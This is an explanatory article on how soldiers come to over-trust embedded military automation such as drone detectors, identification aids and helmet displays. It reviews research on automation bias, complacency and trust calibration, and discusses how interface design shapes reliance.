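# Human-machine interfaces and over-confidence in military AI: how trust in autonomous systems can leave soldiers unprotected

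## What does it mean to trust a military machine too much?

Over-confidence in a military system is the belief that it is more capable than it is, or that it covers more threats than it does. People can be over-confident in any embedded autonomous system, meaning software built into a weapon, vehicle, sensor or soldier's kit that detects, classifies, recommends or acts with little or no human input. Soldiers usually see only the software's human-machine interface, which consists of the displays, alarms, symbols, controls and default settings through which a person and a system exchange information and instructions. They judge what the system can do, and decide how much to leave to it, based on the interface and what instructors and manufacturers tell them.

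The systems range from simple alarms to weapons that can fire without an order. *Wearable drone detection identifies threats over 3 miles away* (Szondy, 2026) describes a 975-gram warning sensor that a soldier can wear, with a range of up to 6 kilometres against drones that emit control signals. *These soldiers are finding ways to see enemy drones before they strike* (South, 2025) reports that American soldiers have mounted passive sensors on armoured vehicles for the same purpose and relay detections to air-defence units. Identification aids help to tell friend from foe. One of them, IFF (identification friend or foe), queries an aircraft or vehicle electronically and marks it friendly if it answers correctly. Automated air defence tracks aircraft and missiles and can engage them. Vehicle active protection detects an incoming rocket or missile and tries to destroy it before it hits. Jammers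 disrupt radio links, and soldier-worn displays put symbols in front of the wearer's eyes. Targeting software is a decision-support system, which means that it recommends what to strike and a person can accept or reject the recommendation.

An armoured vehicle with a crew of three could carry an automatic drone detector and jammer on its roof. Real kits come close to this. Defence Blog's *DZYNE’s new vehicle kit finds drone operators up to 34 km away* describes a rooftop detector that picks up the radio link between a drone and its operator, identifies the signal, finds its direction and, where terrain and signal allow, calculates the operator's position. A military police crew in the Washington area used it to locate a drone pilot 17.9 kilometres away and read the coordinates off a tablet in the cabin. According to Army Recognition's *DZYNE Dronebuster vehicle kits bring mobile counter drone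 protection for convoys* (2025), the operator of a related kit with countermeasures can select one by hand or let the whole sequence run automatically, while AI software and a continuously updated drone library help with identification.

A protective system's coverage is the set of threats it works against and the conditions it works in. The imagined crew's kit covers drones flown by radio, but not drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. Video and commands pass along the cable, so there is almost no radio signal to detect and no radio link to jam. Braszko (2025) notes in *Fiber Optic Drones*, an article for the US Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned, that the onboard electronics still emit weak signals, but these are difficult to detect. A crew that thinks of its kit as "the drone protection" overestimates its coverage, even if every part works perfectly.

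### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people and automation. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. This attitude is distinct from reliance, which is what the person goes on to do. Over-reliance means leaving more to a system than its performance justifies.

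Lee and See separate attitude from behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. The vehicle commander may trust the jammer completely but not use it because the drone arrives before anyone can switch it on. Self-confidence also affects behaviour. In the experiments that Lee and See review, operators who were sure of their own skill and doubtful of the automation tended towards manual control, while those with little confidence in themselves tended to rely on the automation. Observers therefore cannot infer a crew's beliefs from its behaviour alone. A crew that relies on the detector to watch the whole sky may think the detector excellent, or may have no one free to look up.

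Calibration is the match between how much people trust a system and how well it performs in the current conditions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add two further properties, because a crew's trust can be about right on average and still be wrong nearly all the time. As an invented example, suppose the detector catches 95 of every 100 radio-controlled drones over open fields and 55 of every 100 in a town, but the crew expects it to catch 75 everywhere. The crew then trusts it too little in the fields and too much in the town. Lee and See would say this trust has poor resolution, because a large change in capability produces little or no change in trust.

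The other property is specificity. Functional specificity means that people hold separate levels of trust for separate functions, so the crew might trust the kit to detect a drone but doubt its ability to identify one. Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from one moment or situation to the next, for instance as the vehicle drives from the fields into the town. People's trust is sometimes specific. In two of the studies in the review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. But those operators were running simulated industrial plants, where conditions are very different from those in a vehicle under attack, and Lee and See warn that laboratory results may not carry over to operational settings.

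Lee and See sort the information people base their trust on into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does and has done, such as how many drones it has detected. *Process* is how it works, in this case by detecting radio signals. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. A hundred correct alarms about radio-controlled drones can make a crew that judges the detector only by its record steadily more confident, but they provide no information about whether it can detect a drone controlled by cable. A crew can quickly work out that it can't if they know the detector relies on radio signals.

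New users often have no experience of how a system performs. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators began with a high level of trust, before they had seen much of the automation's behaviour, because they had read a description of its purpose. A briefing or sales brochure could plausibly have the same effect on a vehicle crew. Trust can also carry over from other equipment. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) mention a study in which drivers who first used a more capable automated system then placed the same trust in other systems, which might be less capable. Soldiers who change vehicles or receive a cheaper detector are in much the same position.

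### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the ways people deal with automation into four categories, whose names are still used. *Use* is when operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor poorly or make biased decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. For example, a conscientious crew that relies on a radio detector to find cable-guided drones is misusing it.

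*Disuse* is the neglect or under-use of automation. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and trace many of them to designers setting an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. For example, a detector might examine 1,000 radio signals in a week, 5 of them from hostile drones. If it flags all 5 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 995, it raises about 20 false alarms. Only one alarm in five is then real, even though the detector has classified 98 per cent of the signals correctly. This gives the crew a reason to start ignoring the alarms, but a crew that does so will sooner or later ignore a real drone.

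*Abuse* is the fault of designers and managers rather than the operator. It occurs when designers automate a function, or managers introduce the automation, without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. An army would be doing this if it installed the detector, removed the soldier who used to watch the sky, and assumed that the driver could keep an eye on the tablet. According to Parasuraman and Riley, abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so an inquiry into why a crew relied too much on a system should also examine the decisions of the people who designed and introduced it.

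### When the system gives advice

Each time the tablet shows a result, the system is right or wrong, and the crew relies on it or does not.

| | The crew relies on the system | The crew does not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is right | Justified reliance: the tablet marks a drone as hostile, the crew jams it, and the drone loses its link | Rejected good advice: the crew dismisses a correct alarm and the drone strikes. Algorithm aversion belongs here |
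| The system is wrong | Commission error: the tablet marks the unit's own reconnaissance drone as hostile and the crew jams it | Justified rejection: the crew checks by radio, learns that the drone is friendly and leaves the jammer off |

People make a commission error when they act on a system's wrong advice, and show algorithm aversion when they reject advice that is good enough to follow. Both can get people killed, and reducing one can increase the other, because a crew that has learnt to doubt every alarm will make fewer commission errors but dismiss more real drones. Kahn and colleagues find harm from both in military systems, using the US Army's Patriot missile system to illustrate commission errors and the US Navy's Aegis combat system to illustrate a bias against the automation.

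The table sorts single events, and a single event cannot show whether a crew relies on a system too much. Suppose the "hostile" label is right 90 times in 100 and the crew, judging without it, would be right 70 times in 100. A crew that always follows the label makes 10 commission errors in every 100 cases but still does better than it would alone, at least if all the errors are about equally serious. Lee and See make the general point that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some of the outcomes will be wrong. If the vehicle then moves next to the site where its own brigade launches drones, and the label is right only half the time there, the same habit becomes over-reliance. To establish over-reliance, an investigator therefore has to know how well the system performed in those conditions and what other information the crew had.

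### When the system is silent

The table does not cover a drone that never appears on the tablet. Failing to act because the system gave no warning is called an omission error. Alberdi et al. (2009) give the example of software that highlights targets on a radar screen. If it fails to highlight one, even an experienced operator may overlook a target they would have spotted without the software. Lee and See recount how the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and, because the crew did not intervene, the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

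Omission and commission errors can both come from automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. But they feel different from inside the vehicle. An alarm gives the crew something to examine, such as a symbol, a bearing, or perhaps a type of drone. When the detector is silent, the crew has nothing to examine and cannot tell whether the sky is empty, the detector has missed a drone it should have caught, or the drone is of a kind it cannot detect. In the last case, a maintenance check would find no fault because the equipment has none.

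Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which in this narrower sense than the one above means carrying on as normal while there is no alarm. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which missed threats and false alarms affected the two differently. The paper describes the reason as still unclear. One kind of error may simply be easier to notice, or the two kinds may affect trust differently. Whatever the reason, a crew could doubt its detector's alarms yet too readily assume that there is no threat when it is silent, and a single question about how much they trust the detector would miss this. People also look less often for themselves when a system usually works, which is a matter of attention as much as belief.

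### A wrong action and a missing defence

Misplaced trust harms people in two ways. In the first, soldiers act wrongly because they trust what a system shows them. The imagined crew loses a friendly drone, but an air-defence crew that makes the same kind of mistake may shoot down a friendly aircraft. The people harmed often had no part in the decision.

In the second, soldiers lack a defence that they believed they had. They are usually the ones harmed, and the decision behind the harm may come hours or weeks before the attack. Braszko's advice on defending against fibre-optic drones includes precautions that a crew might neglect: listening for the drones, which are louder because of the spool's weight; watching for the glint of the cable; digging in with top cover; hanging nets over openings and trenches; and using camouflage and decoys. All of this takes labour and attention, and a crew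 that believes the rooftop kit deals with drones has an obvious reason to skip it. When a drone on a cable arrives, the crew's omission error in the final seconds follows these earlier omissions.

The two harms can overlap. If the tablet marks a hostile drone as friendly and the crew lets it pass, the crew has both acted on wrong advice and gone without a defence. An investigator looking into the wrong action needs to know what the system showed and whether anyone could have checked it in time, while explaining the missing defence requires finding out what the crew thought the system covered and what they would have done had they known what it actually covered.

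Failing to supply soldiers with equipment is different from soldiers trusting a machine too much. If a drone kills a crew that knew it had no jammer, the cause may be a shortage, a budget or a late delivery, but not the crew's trust in machines. The same is true of a crew that has a radio detector and understands that it cannot detect a drone on a cable, but has no nets to hang and no time to dig. Its trust is well calibrated, but it is still exposed. However, if headquarters has wrongly assured a crew without a jammer that another vehicle's jammer covers the whole column, trust is part of the explanation, because the crew may have given up precautions it could have taken.

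## Why do people stop checking a machine that usually works?

A crew that has just received a drone detector will probably check it against their own eyes for the first few days. When the tablet shows nothing, someone still puts their head out of the hatch and looks around for, say, 30 seconds. If one clear reading in 20 is wrong, the lookout finds a missed drone for every ten minutes of looking. If one in 1,000 is wrong, finding one takes more than eight hours of looking. With the better detector, each look is less likely to find a drone, but it takes just as long and leaves the lookout just as exposed to fire. Meanwhile, the radio, the map and the road all need attention, and checking them is useful immediately. The looks get shorter and less frequent, even if nobody decides to stop.

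It is sensible for a crew to check a more reliable detector less often. Complacency means only checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant. But a crew can't learn much about rare failures from a short period of use. A detector that is wrong once in 100 readings has about a 13 per cent chance of making no errors in 200 readings. A crew that has seen no errors in a fortnight therefore can't be sure whether they have that detector or one that is wrong a tenth as often.

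### How attention drifts

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

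The study compared steady with changing performance, so it does not show that a more accurate routine makes people more complacent. Some people in the group that did worse had a routine that was steadily poor. That group plausibly settled into a fixed way of dividing their attention because nothing prompted them to revise it, while the other group was reminded every ten minutes that the routine could get worse.

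When participants had only the systems to watch, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automated routine performed steadily. Competing tasks therefore mattered a great deal. A soldier whose only job is to watch the sky is in a much better position than a driver who is supposed to glance at it. Parasuraman and Riley later listed workload among the main influences on monitoring, along with how reliable and consistent the automation is and how prominently it displays its state.

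Medical research complicates the single-task result. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in cancer detection on scans and in computerised readings of heart tracings, even when clinicians had no other task. The two findings are compatible if automation bias depends on how much effort checking takes. In the flight simulation, a look at the display was probably enough to reveal a malfunction, but a radiologist checking a computer's reading has to read the scan again.

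Stress and hurry probably make checking even harder. Michael Hay, an army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that stress, fatigue and information overload push leaders towards mental shortcuts, and that accepting a confident answer from an AI system is a very convenient one. Hay acknowledges that nobody yet knows how strongly this will affect army units in combat, and wants the US Army to test it on tired soldiers in realistic exercises.

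The evidence on time pressure is more mixed than this argument suggests. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. Under time pressure, they did not abandon a correct estimate for wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were considerably larger. Because the pathologists had already made their own estimates, the experiment could not show whether people in a hurry skip making one, which is the more likely danger in a vehicle under attack.

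### Worse with an aid than without one

To show that an aid makes people less vigilant, researchers need a comparison group doing the same job without it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports such a comparison in a simulated flight task. Much of the detail comes from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on what appears to be the same experiment.

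Eighty students each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or when gauges entered a red zone. There were 100 such events. Half of the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

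On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or about 41 per cent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 per cent, so the events were easy to see for anyone who was looking. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

The aided students steered no better than the others and found the session just as difficult. This does not fit well with the idea that people shift attention from a reliable machine to other tasks. Steering demanded the most continuous attention, but it showed no benefit from any effort the students saved on the gauges. They may have stopped making that effort rather than redirecting it.

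### When two people are no better than one

In another study in the same report, adding a second person to watch the system did not reduce errors. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Both members of each pair were responsible for watching the system, but the second also did multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. Across the whole study, people missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions.

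Each member of a pair may leave the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. But a machine can also remove occasions for crew members to check each other. In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) studied airline crews dealing with an engine shutdown in a NASA simulator. Some crews had the usual paper checklist, which one pilot reads aloud. Others had an electronic one, and in its most automatic version the computer detected which steps were complete and marked them green. A crew could then learn the aircraft's condition from the checklist without looking at the instruments.

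This experiment produced one of the most quoted figures in the field. As Jovchevski and colleagues recount it, the automated checklist advised shutting down the wrong engine, and 75 per cent of the pilots using it complied, compared with 25 per cent of those using a paper checklist. Only twelve two-pilot crews took part, four for each type of checklist, so the percentages would mean three of the four crews in one group and one of the four in the other, and a difference of two crews is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

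Mosier and colleagues drew a more modest and more plausible conclusion, that making a checklist more automatic discourages crews from gathering information and may lead to dangerous errors. They concluded the same about crews who performed the steps from memory. Evidently, crews can rely on a well-drilled routine instead of looking at the instruments, much as they can rely on a computer.

According to Hay's account for the Modern War Institute, the crews with automated cues also talked less to each other before acting. Talking is a form of checking. When one pilot reads out an item and the other looks at the instrument and answers, both have a chance to notice that something is wrong. A vehicle crew used to check in the same way, by calling out what they could see on each side. Once the tablet shows a clear sky, nobody sees a need to ask, and the soldier who half-heard a drone has no obvious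 moment to mention it.

### Unused skills and failed recoveries

The laboratory effects appear within an hour or two, too soon for anyone to have forgotten how to do the job. Skill loss happens more slowly and makes these effects worse. A lookout who seldom has to pick out a drone by its sound gets worse at it, so each check is less likely to reveal an error and there is even less reason to make the next one. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish the erosion of skills people once had from the loss of opportunities to develop them. The second may be more serious for an army with a steady flow of recruits, since soldiers who join after the detector arrives may never learn to manage without it. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest that people who seldom exercise their judgement can lose confidence in it. Such a person might defer to the machine even after correctly seeing that it is wrong.

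How much work a system takes over also affects how well people cope when it fails. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments to compare degrees of automation, from software that filters information to software that chooses or carries out an action. With more automation, people performed better in routine operation and had less work to do. When the automation failed, they performed worse, and they knew less about what was going on. These losses were most likely once the software went from analysing information to selecting the action.

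Both results have the same cause. A soldier deciding whether to jam a signal has to combine its bearing and strength with the locations of friendly drones. This takes effort, but it keeps the soldier's picture of the situation up to date. If software does this work and displays only a recommendation to jam, the soldier acts faster as long as the software works. If it fails, the soldier has to build the picture from scratch while a drone approaches. An army that tests such a system only when it is working will therefore see the benefits of more automation but miss the drawbacks.

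### More accurate systems and more bias

These mechanisms together produce a paradox. As a system becomes more accurate, people have less reason to check it and less practice at doing so, and they may catch a smaller share of its remaining errors. Measured by that share, automation bias gets worse as the machine gets better. The number of errors that get through depends on two things:

uncaught errors = number of readings × system's error rate × share of errors the crew fails to catch

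The following invented figures compare three detectors over 1,000 readings each.

| Detector | Wrong readings | Share the crew fails to catch | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| Slightly better | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Much better | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The crew with the much better detector is the most complacent, but it is also the safest, provided that all errors are about equally harmful. The slightly better detector leads to more uncaught errors than the original because its crew relaxed by more than the detector improved. The number of uncaught errors falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the uncaught share grows. That share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a detector that makes fewer than 30 errors in 1,000 leads to fewer uncaught errors than the original even if its crew never checks anything.

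Skitka and colleagues state in the published abstract of their simulated-cockpit study that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. Yet in the NASA report, Skitka gives overall scores of 88.67 correct responses out of 100 with the aid and 83.68 without it. Both can be true if the abstract refers to the events on which the aid failed. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it made about 5 errors and the others about 16. On the 12 events where it failed, the aided students made about 6.4 errors and the others almost none. Overall, the aid reduced errors by nearly a third, even though it introduced a kind of error that students without it almost never made.

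Whether that trade is good depends on how serious each error is. The simulation counted every event the same. If the 12 failures had been attacks and the other 88 events routine reports, the aided group would have been far worse off. Military errors are rarely equally serious, and an enemy who learns which attacks a detector misses can use them more often, so the detector's past error rate is a poor guide to its future performance.

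In some tasks, people should leave the machine alone. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual still instructs them to watch the launch closely. This is reasonable for the few seconds a launch lasts, but people are bad at sustaining the attention a vehicle crew would need to watch a nearly perfect detector all day.

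### A shortcut or too much trust?

Researchers disagree about what automation bias is. One account, which Jovchevski and colleagues trace to work by Mosier, Skitka and others in the late 1990s, is that it is a mental shortcut. People try to spend as little effort as they can on a decision, so they use the machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence, even if they don't think especially highly of the machine. The other account, which Parasuraman and Manzey set out in 2010, is that complacency and automation bias both result from excessive trust. People follow the system because they believe it is better than it is.

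Jovchevski and colleagues think each account describes a real kind of case. In what they call *weak* automation bias, a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence that contradicts it. In *strong* automation bias, the person has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway. The vehicle crew shows the weak form if they jam a drone marked "hostile" without radioing to ask whose it is. They show the strong form if they radio, hear that it is friendly, and jam it because the tablet is usually right. Saving effort does not explain the second case well, because the crew has already checked.

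The cockpit experiment offers some support for the shortcut account. The aid announced 94 per cent of events. The students who used it estimated about 81 per cent on average, yet they relied on it heavily. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students used prescribing software. When the software's advice was wrong, the students made more errors than they did without it, partly because they consulted less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

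In the cockpit study, however, Skitka found that students followed more wrong instructions if they thought the aid made them more accurate (a correlation of 0.59) or let them hand over responsibility (0.66). They reported these beliefs after the session, so they may partly have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, provides better evidence of excessive trust. Participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate in a game. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, only 6 per cent chose to cooperate. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate, 44 per cent did so, against their own judgement. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect.

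The pathologists adopted advice that contradicted their own assessment in 67 of their 560 AI-assisted estimates. The change improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct one with a wrong one 38 times. The experiment reported those 38 cases as a 7 per cent rate of automation bias. That rate is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the 65 per cent of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed.

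The pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a system with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply to this objection that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system can do, however confident the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system had little data on people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its verdict on one of them because it is usually accurate. The argument is convincing when the operator knows of the weakness. A crew makes the same mistake if it knows its detector only picks up radio signals, hears a drone, and still trusts the tablet that shows nothing. But the argument is weaker when only the outcome reveals the error, since even justified reliance sometimes ends badly. The pathologists made 38 harmful changes and 29 helpful ones, which is thin evidence that they trusted the AI too much.

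Some people also go along with a system to protect themselves, which neither account covers. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of risk-assessment software but preferred to use it, because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Hay sees the same temptation for commanders, who can defend a bad decision more easily if an advanced system recommended it.

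Jovchevski and colleagues also do not count an error as automation bias if the person had no reasonable chance to check the machine's output. Their example is Lavender, the Israeli military's software for generating lists of targets in Gaza, whose recommendations human analysts reportedly approved in a few seconds each. They argue that the resulting deaths come from wrongful use of the system to the extent that the analysts had no time to verify its recommendations. It therefore matters who set the pace of work.

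These explanations call for different remedies. If crews are taking a shortcut, commanders can make checking quicker, give someone time to do it, and hold people responsible for the accuracy of the result. Jovchevski and colleagues cite experiments by Skitka's group in which holding people accountable for accuracy or overall performance reduced both omission and commission errors, while holding them accountable for the steering task did not.

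Easier access to the evidence will help less if crews trust the system too much, because some will see the evidence and discount it. These crews need reasons to doubt the system in the case at hand. Jovchevski and colleagues favour two design tools to provide these. *Reflection machines* are programs that question the operator about a recommendation before the operator acts on it, for instance by asking what else could explain the data. *Defeaters* are built-in signals that a recommendation may be wrong. Some cast doubt on the data, such as a warning on the vehicle's tablet that hills are blocking reception. Others give evidence for a different conclusion, such as the sound of a drone picked up by a microphone while the radio detector shows nothing. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that some decisions do not allow time for reflection, and that operators may come to ignore defeaters if there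 are too many.

Alberdi et al. warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead investigators about causes and so lead to remedies that do not work. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

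## How does the interface change how far people rely on a system?

If a tablet shows the word "hostile" in the same red capitals whether the detector's confidence is very high or barely above its threshold, the crew cannot tell whether a particular alert is a mistake. They may know that the detector makes mistakes, but training can do little to help them recognize one from this display. The display's designer also decides how much the crew sees of the sensors, the evidence and the age of the data, and each of these choices affects how much the crew leaves to the machine.

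### A label or a probability

Detection software typically calculates a score and turns it into a label once the score passes a set value. The label is quick to read but leaves out the score. Suppose the detector's labels are right 95 per cent of the time on strong signals and 65 per cent on faint ones, and half of all signals are faint. The crew, judging by eye, ear and radio, would be right 75 per cent of the time on both. If they know only that the detector is right 80 per cent of the time overall, their best choice is to follow it every time, which makes them right 80 per cent of the time too. If the tablet also shows which signals are faint, they can follow the detector on the strong ones and judge the faint ones themselves. They are then right 85 per cent of the time with the same software.

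McGuirl and Sarter tested this idea on thirty instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). The pilots flew a simulator with a decision aid that used a neural network to help them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others saw its current confidence and how that confidence had changed over time. The pilots who saw the updated confidence had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it was wrong. The second result is more interesting for a vehicle crew because it suggests that a falling confidence reading gave pilots a reason to reconsider a decision they had already made.

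A confidence display only helps if the confidence is justified. Software can give a high confidence score to something unlike anything in its training data. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, used a skin-cancer classifier that addresses this by displaying both the strength of its prediction and a reliability score, which measures how closely the network's processing of an image resembles its processing of the training images. In one case the cancer score was 98 out of 100 and the reliability score was 11. A drone detector that showed only the strength of its prediction could be most misleading when a new type of drone appeared.

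### What "unknown" means on a rifle sight

The experiments closest to an infantry soldier's problem concern an identification aid that fits on a rifle. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defence research project, describes the device. When the soldier points the rifle at someone, the aid sends out a laser query. If that person wears a working transponder on their helmet, the transponder replies and the aid marks them as friendly. The aid can't confirm that someone is an enemy, because a person who gives no reply could also be a civilian or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken.

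How ready a soldier should be to fire at an "unknown" depends on what share of unknowns are hostile. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, who ran the project's experiments on trust, measured this with signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. In its simplest form, the theory has the soldier fire when

how much likelier the visible evidence is from an enemy than from a friend > odds that the target is friendly × (harm of shooting a friend ÷ harm of sparing an enemy)

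If 80 of every 100 unknowns are hostile, the odds that an unknown is a friend are 20 to 80, or one to four. If the two errors are equally bad, the soldier should hold fire only when the uniform, weapon and behaviour are more than four times as likely to be seen in a friend as in an enemy. If only half of the unknowns are hostile, the soldier should fire only if that evidence favours an enemy. The same applies when 80 of every 100 are hostile but shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy.

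The researchers can calculate a participant's threshold for shooting from how often they shoot enemies and how often they shoot friends, then compare it with the best threshold. Someone who fires too readily at unknowns relies on the aid too much, and someone who largely ignores its silence relies on it too little. This measures reliance better than counting how often people agree with the aid, because it takes account of how good the aid is.

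Participants in the first experiment were poor at estimating the aid's reliability. Those who believed it was reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more, but belief and reliance were only loosely related. Simply telling participants the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. However, the experimenters knew the right figure because they had set it. In the field, the share of unknowns who are hostile changes from place to place. If a patrol moves from an empty ridge to a village full of allied troops without transponders, an "unknown" is less likely to be hostile, even though the aid and its faults are the same.

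A later experiment in the project compared ways of displaying the reliability figure. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better when a graphic faded as reliability dropped. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined reliability and identification in one symbol instead of showing them separately, probably because a soldier watching the target has no attention left for a second indicator.

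Those studies were simulations, but in *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police soldiers fired live rounds from rifles fitted with an identification aid that was right either every time or 60 per cent of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, and the amount of light significantly affected the results. A soldier who sees less relies more on the aid and has more trouble noticing when it is wrong.

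Soldiers also bring expectations to the display. In another of the Canadian experiments, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage. When the briefing warned of a general threat, they reported more enemies. They were not significantly better at identifying the real ones and were slightly more likely to mistake friends or neutral people for enemies. After such a briefing, a soldier could easily read "unknown" as "hostile".

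### Broken sensors and old positions

An empty screen may mean the sensor has searched and found nothing, a hill is blocking its reception, or someone has knocked the antenna cable loose. If the tablet looks the same in all three cases, the crew will tend to assume the first, since it is usually true. Designers can easily make the cases look different by greying out the parts of the map the sensor can't currently search and changing an icon when the data link fails.

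Bryant's project identified a small version of the problem on the rifle aid. If the soldier has to press a button to send the query, the display needs to confirm that the query was sent. Otherwise the soldier can't tell whether a query went unanswered or was never sent, and if the button has jammed, may mistake a friend for someone without a transponder.

Old data cause a similar confusion because they look like new data. The rifle aid queries a person at the moment of aiming. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) compares this kind of interrogation with blue-force tracking, which shows friendly troops on a map at their last reported positions. If the map updates every 30 seconds, a soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 45 metres between updates, and a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second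 moves 300. The map may then show a friendly vehicle on an empty street when it is already in the next one.

The danger is that a soldier will treat the absence of a blue symbol as evidence that someone is an enemy. A circle that grows around each symbol as the report gets older would help. It shows how far the friendly unit could have moved, which a soldier can use more quickly than a time stamp. The circles also clutter the map, and after a few minutes without updates they will cover most of it, but this accurately reflects how uncertain the units' positions have become.

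### Cues that pull the eye

An accurate cue can also leave a soldier less aware of danger. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) tested 16 people, eight of them from the US Army's reserve training programme or National Guard. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet display and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, and a marker confirmed when the target was in view. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, which never had a cue. The researchers told participants that reporting it took priority over everything else, and gave it a higher contrast than the other targets to make it easier to see.

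The arrows worked well for the targets they marked. Participants found mines much faster with an arrow than without one, with no significant loss of accuracy. But they found the nuclear device 72 per cent of the time when it appeared near a soldier that no arrow marked, and only 53 per cent of the time when it appeared near a tank that an arrow had correctly marked. The device was always within 15 degrees of the other target, so people were facing almost straight at it.

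Part of the drop may come from the experiment's design, because each trial ended once the participant had reported one target. Someone who followed the arrow and reported the tank immediately had no chance to spot the device a second later, as a soldier in the field might. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. But a soldier who has just found a tank may also be too busy to look around.

There is only weak evidence that attaching the marker to the target in the scene, instead of leaving it in a fixed position on the display, solves this problem. Attached symbols helped people notice the device when it was near an uncued soldier, but near a cued tank, where the problem was worse, the difference was not significant. Attached symbols may also slow identification. Participants had to tell friend from foe by the direction a tank or soldier was pointing, and they were somewhat slower with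 attached symbols, although this difference could be due to chance. Yeh and colleagues had foreseen that a marker drawn over a target could hide the features that identify it.

*Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) describes an experiment in which 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets. The researchers varied the visual detail of the terrain and the reliability of the cues. The 2001 journal version again reported that cues helped people find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected targets that had higher priority.

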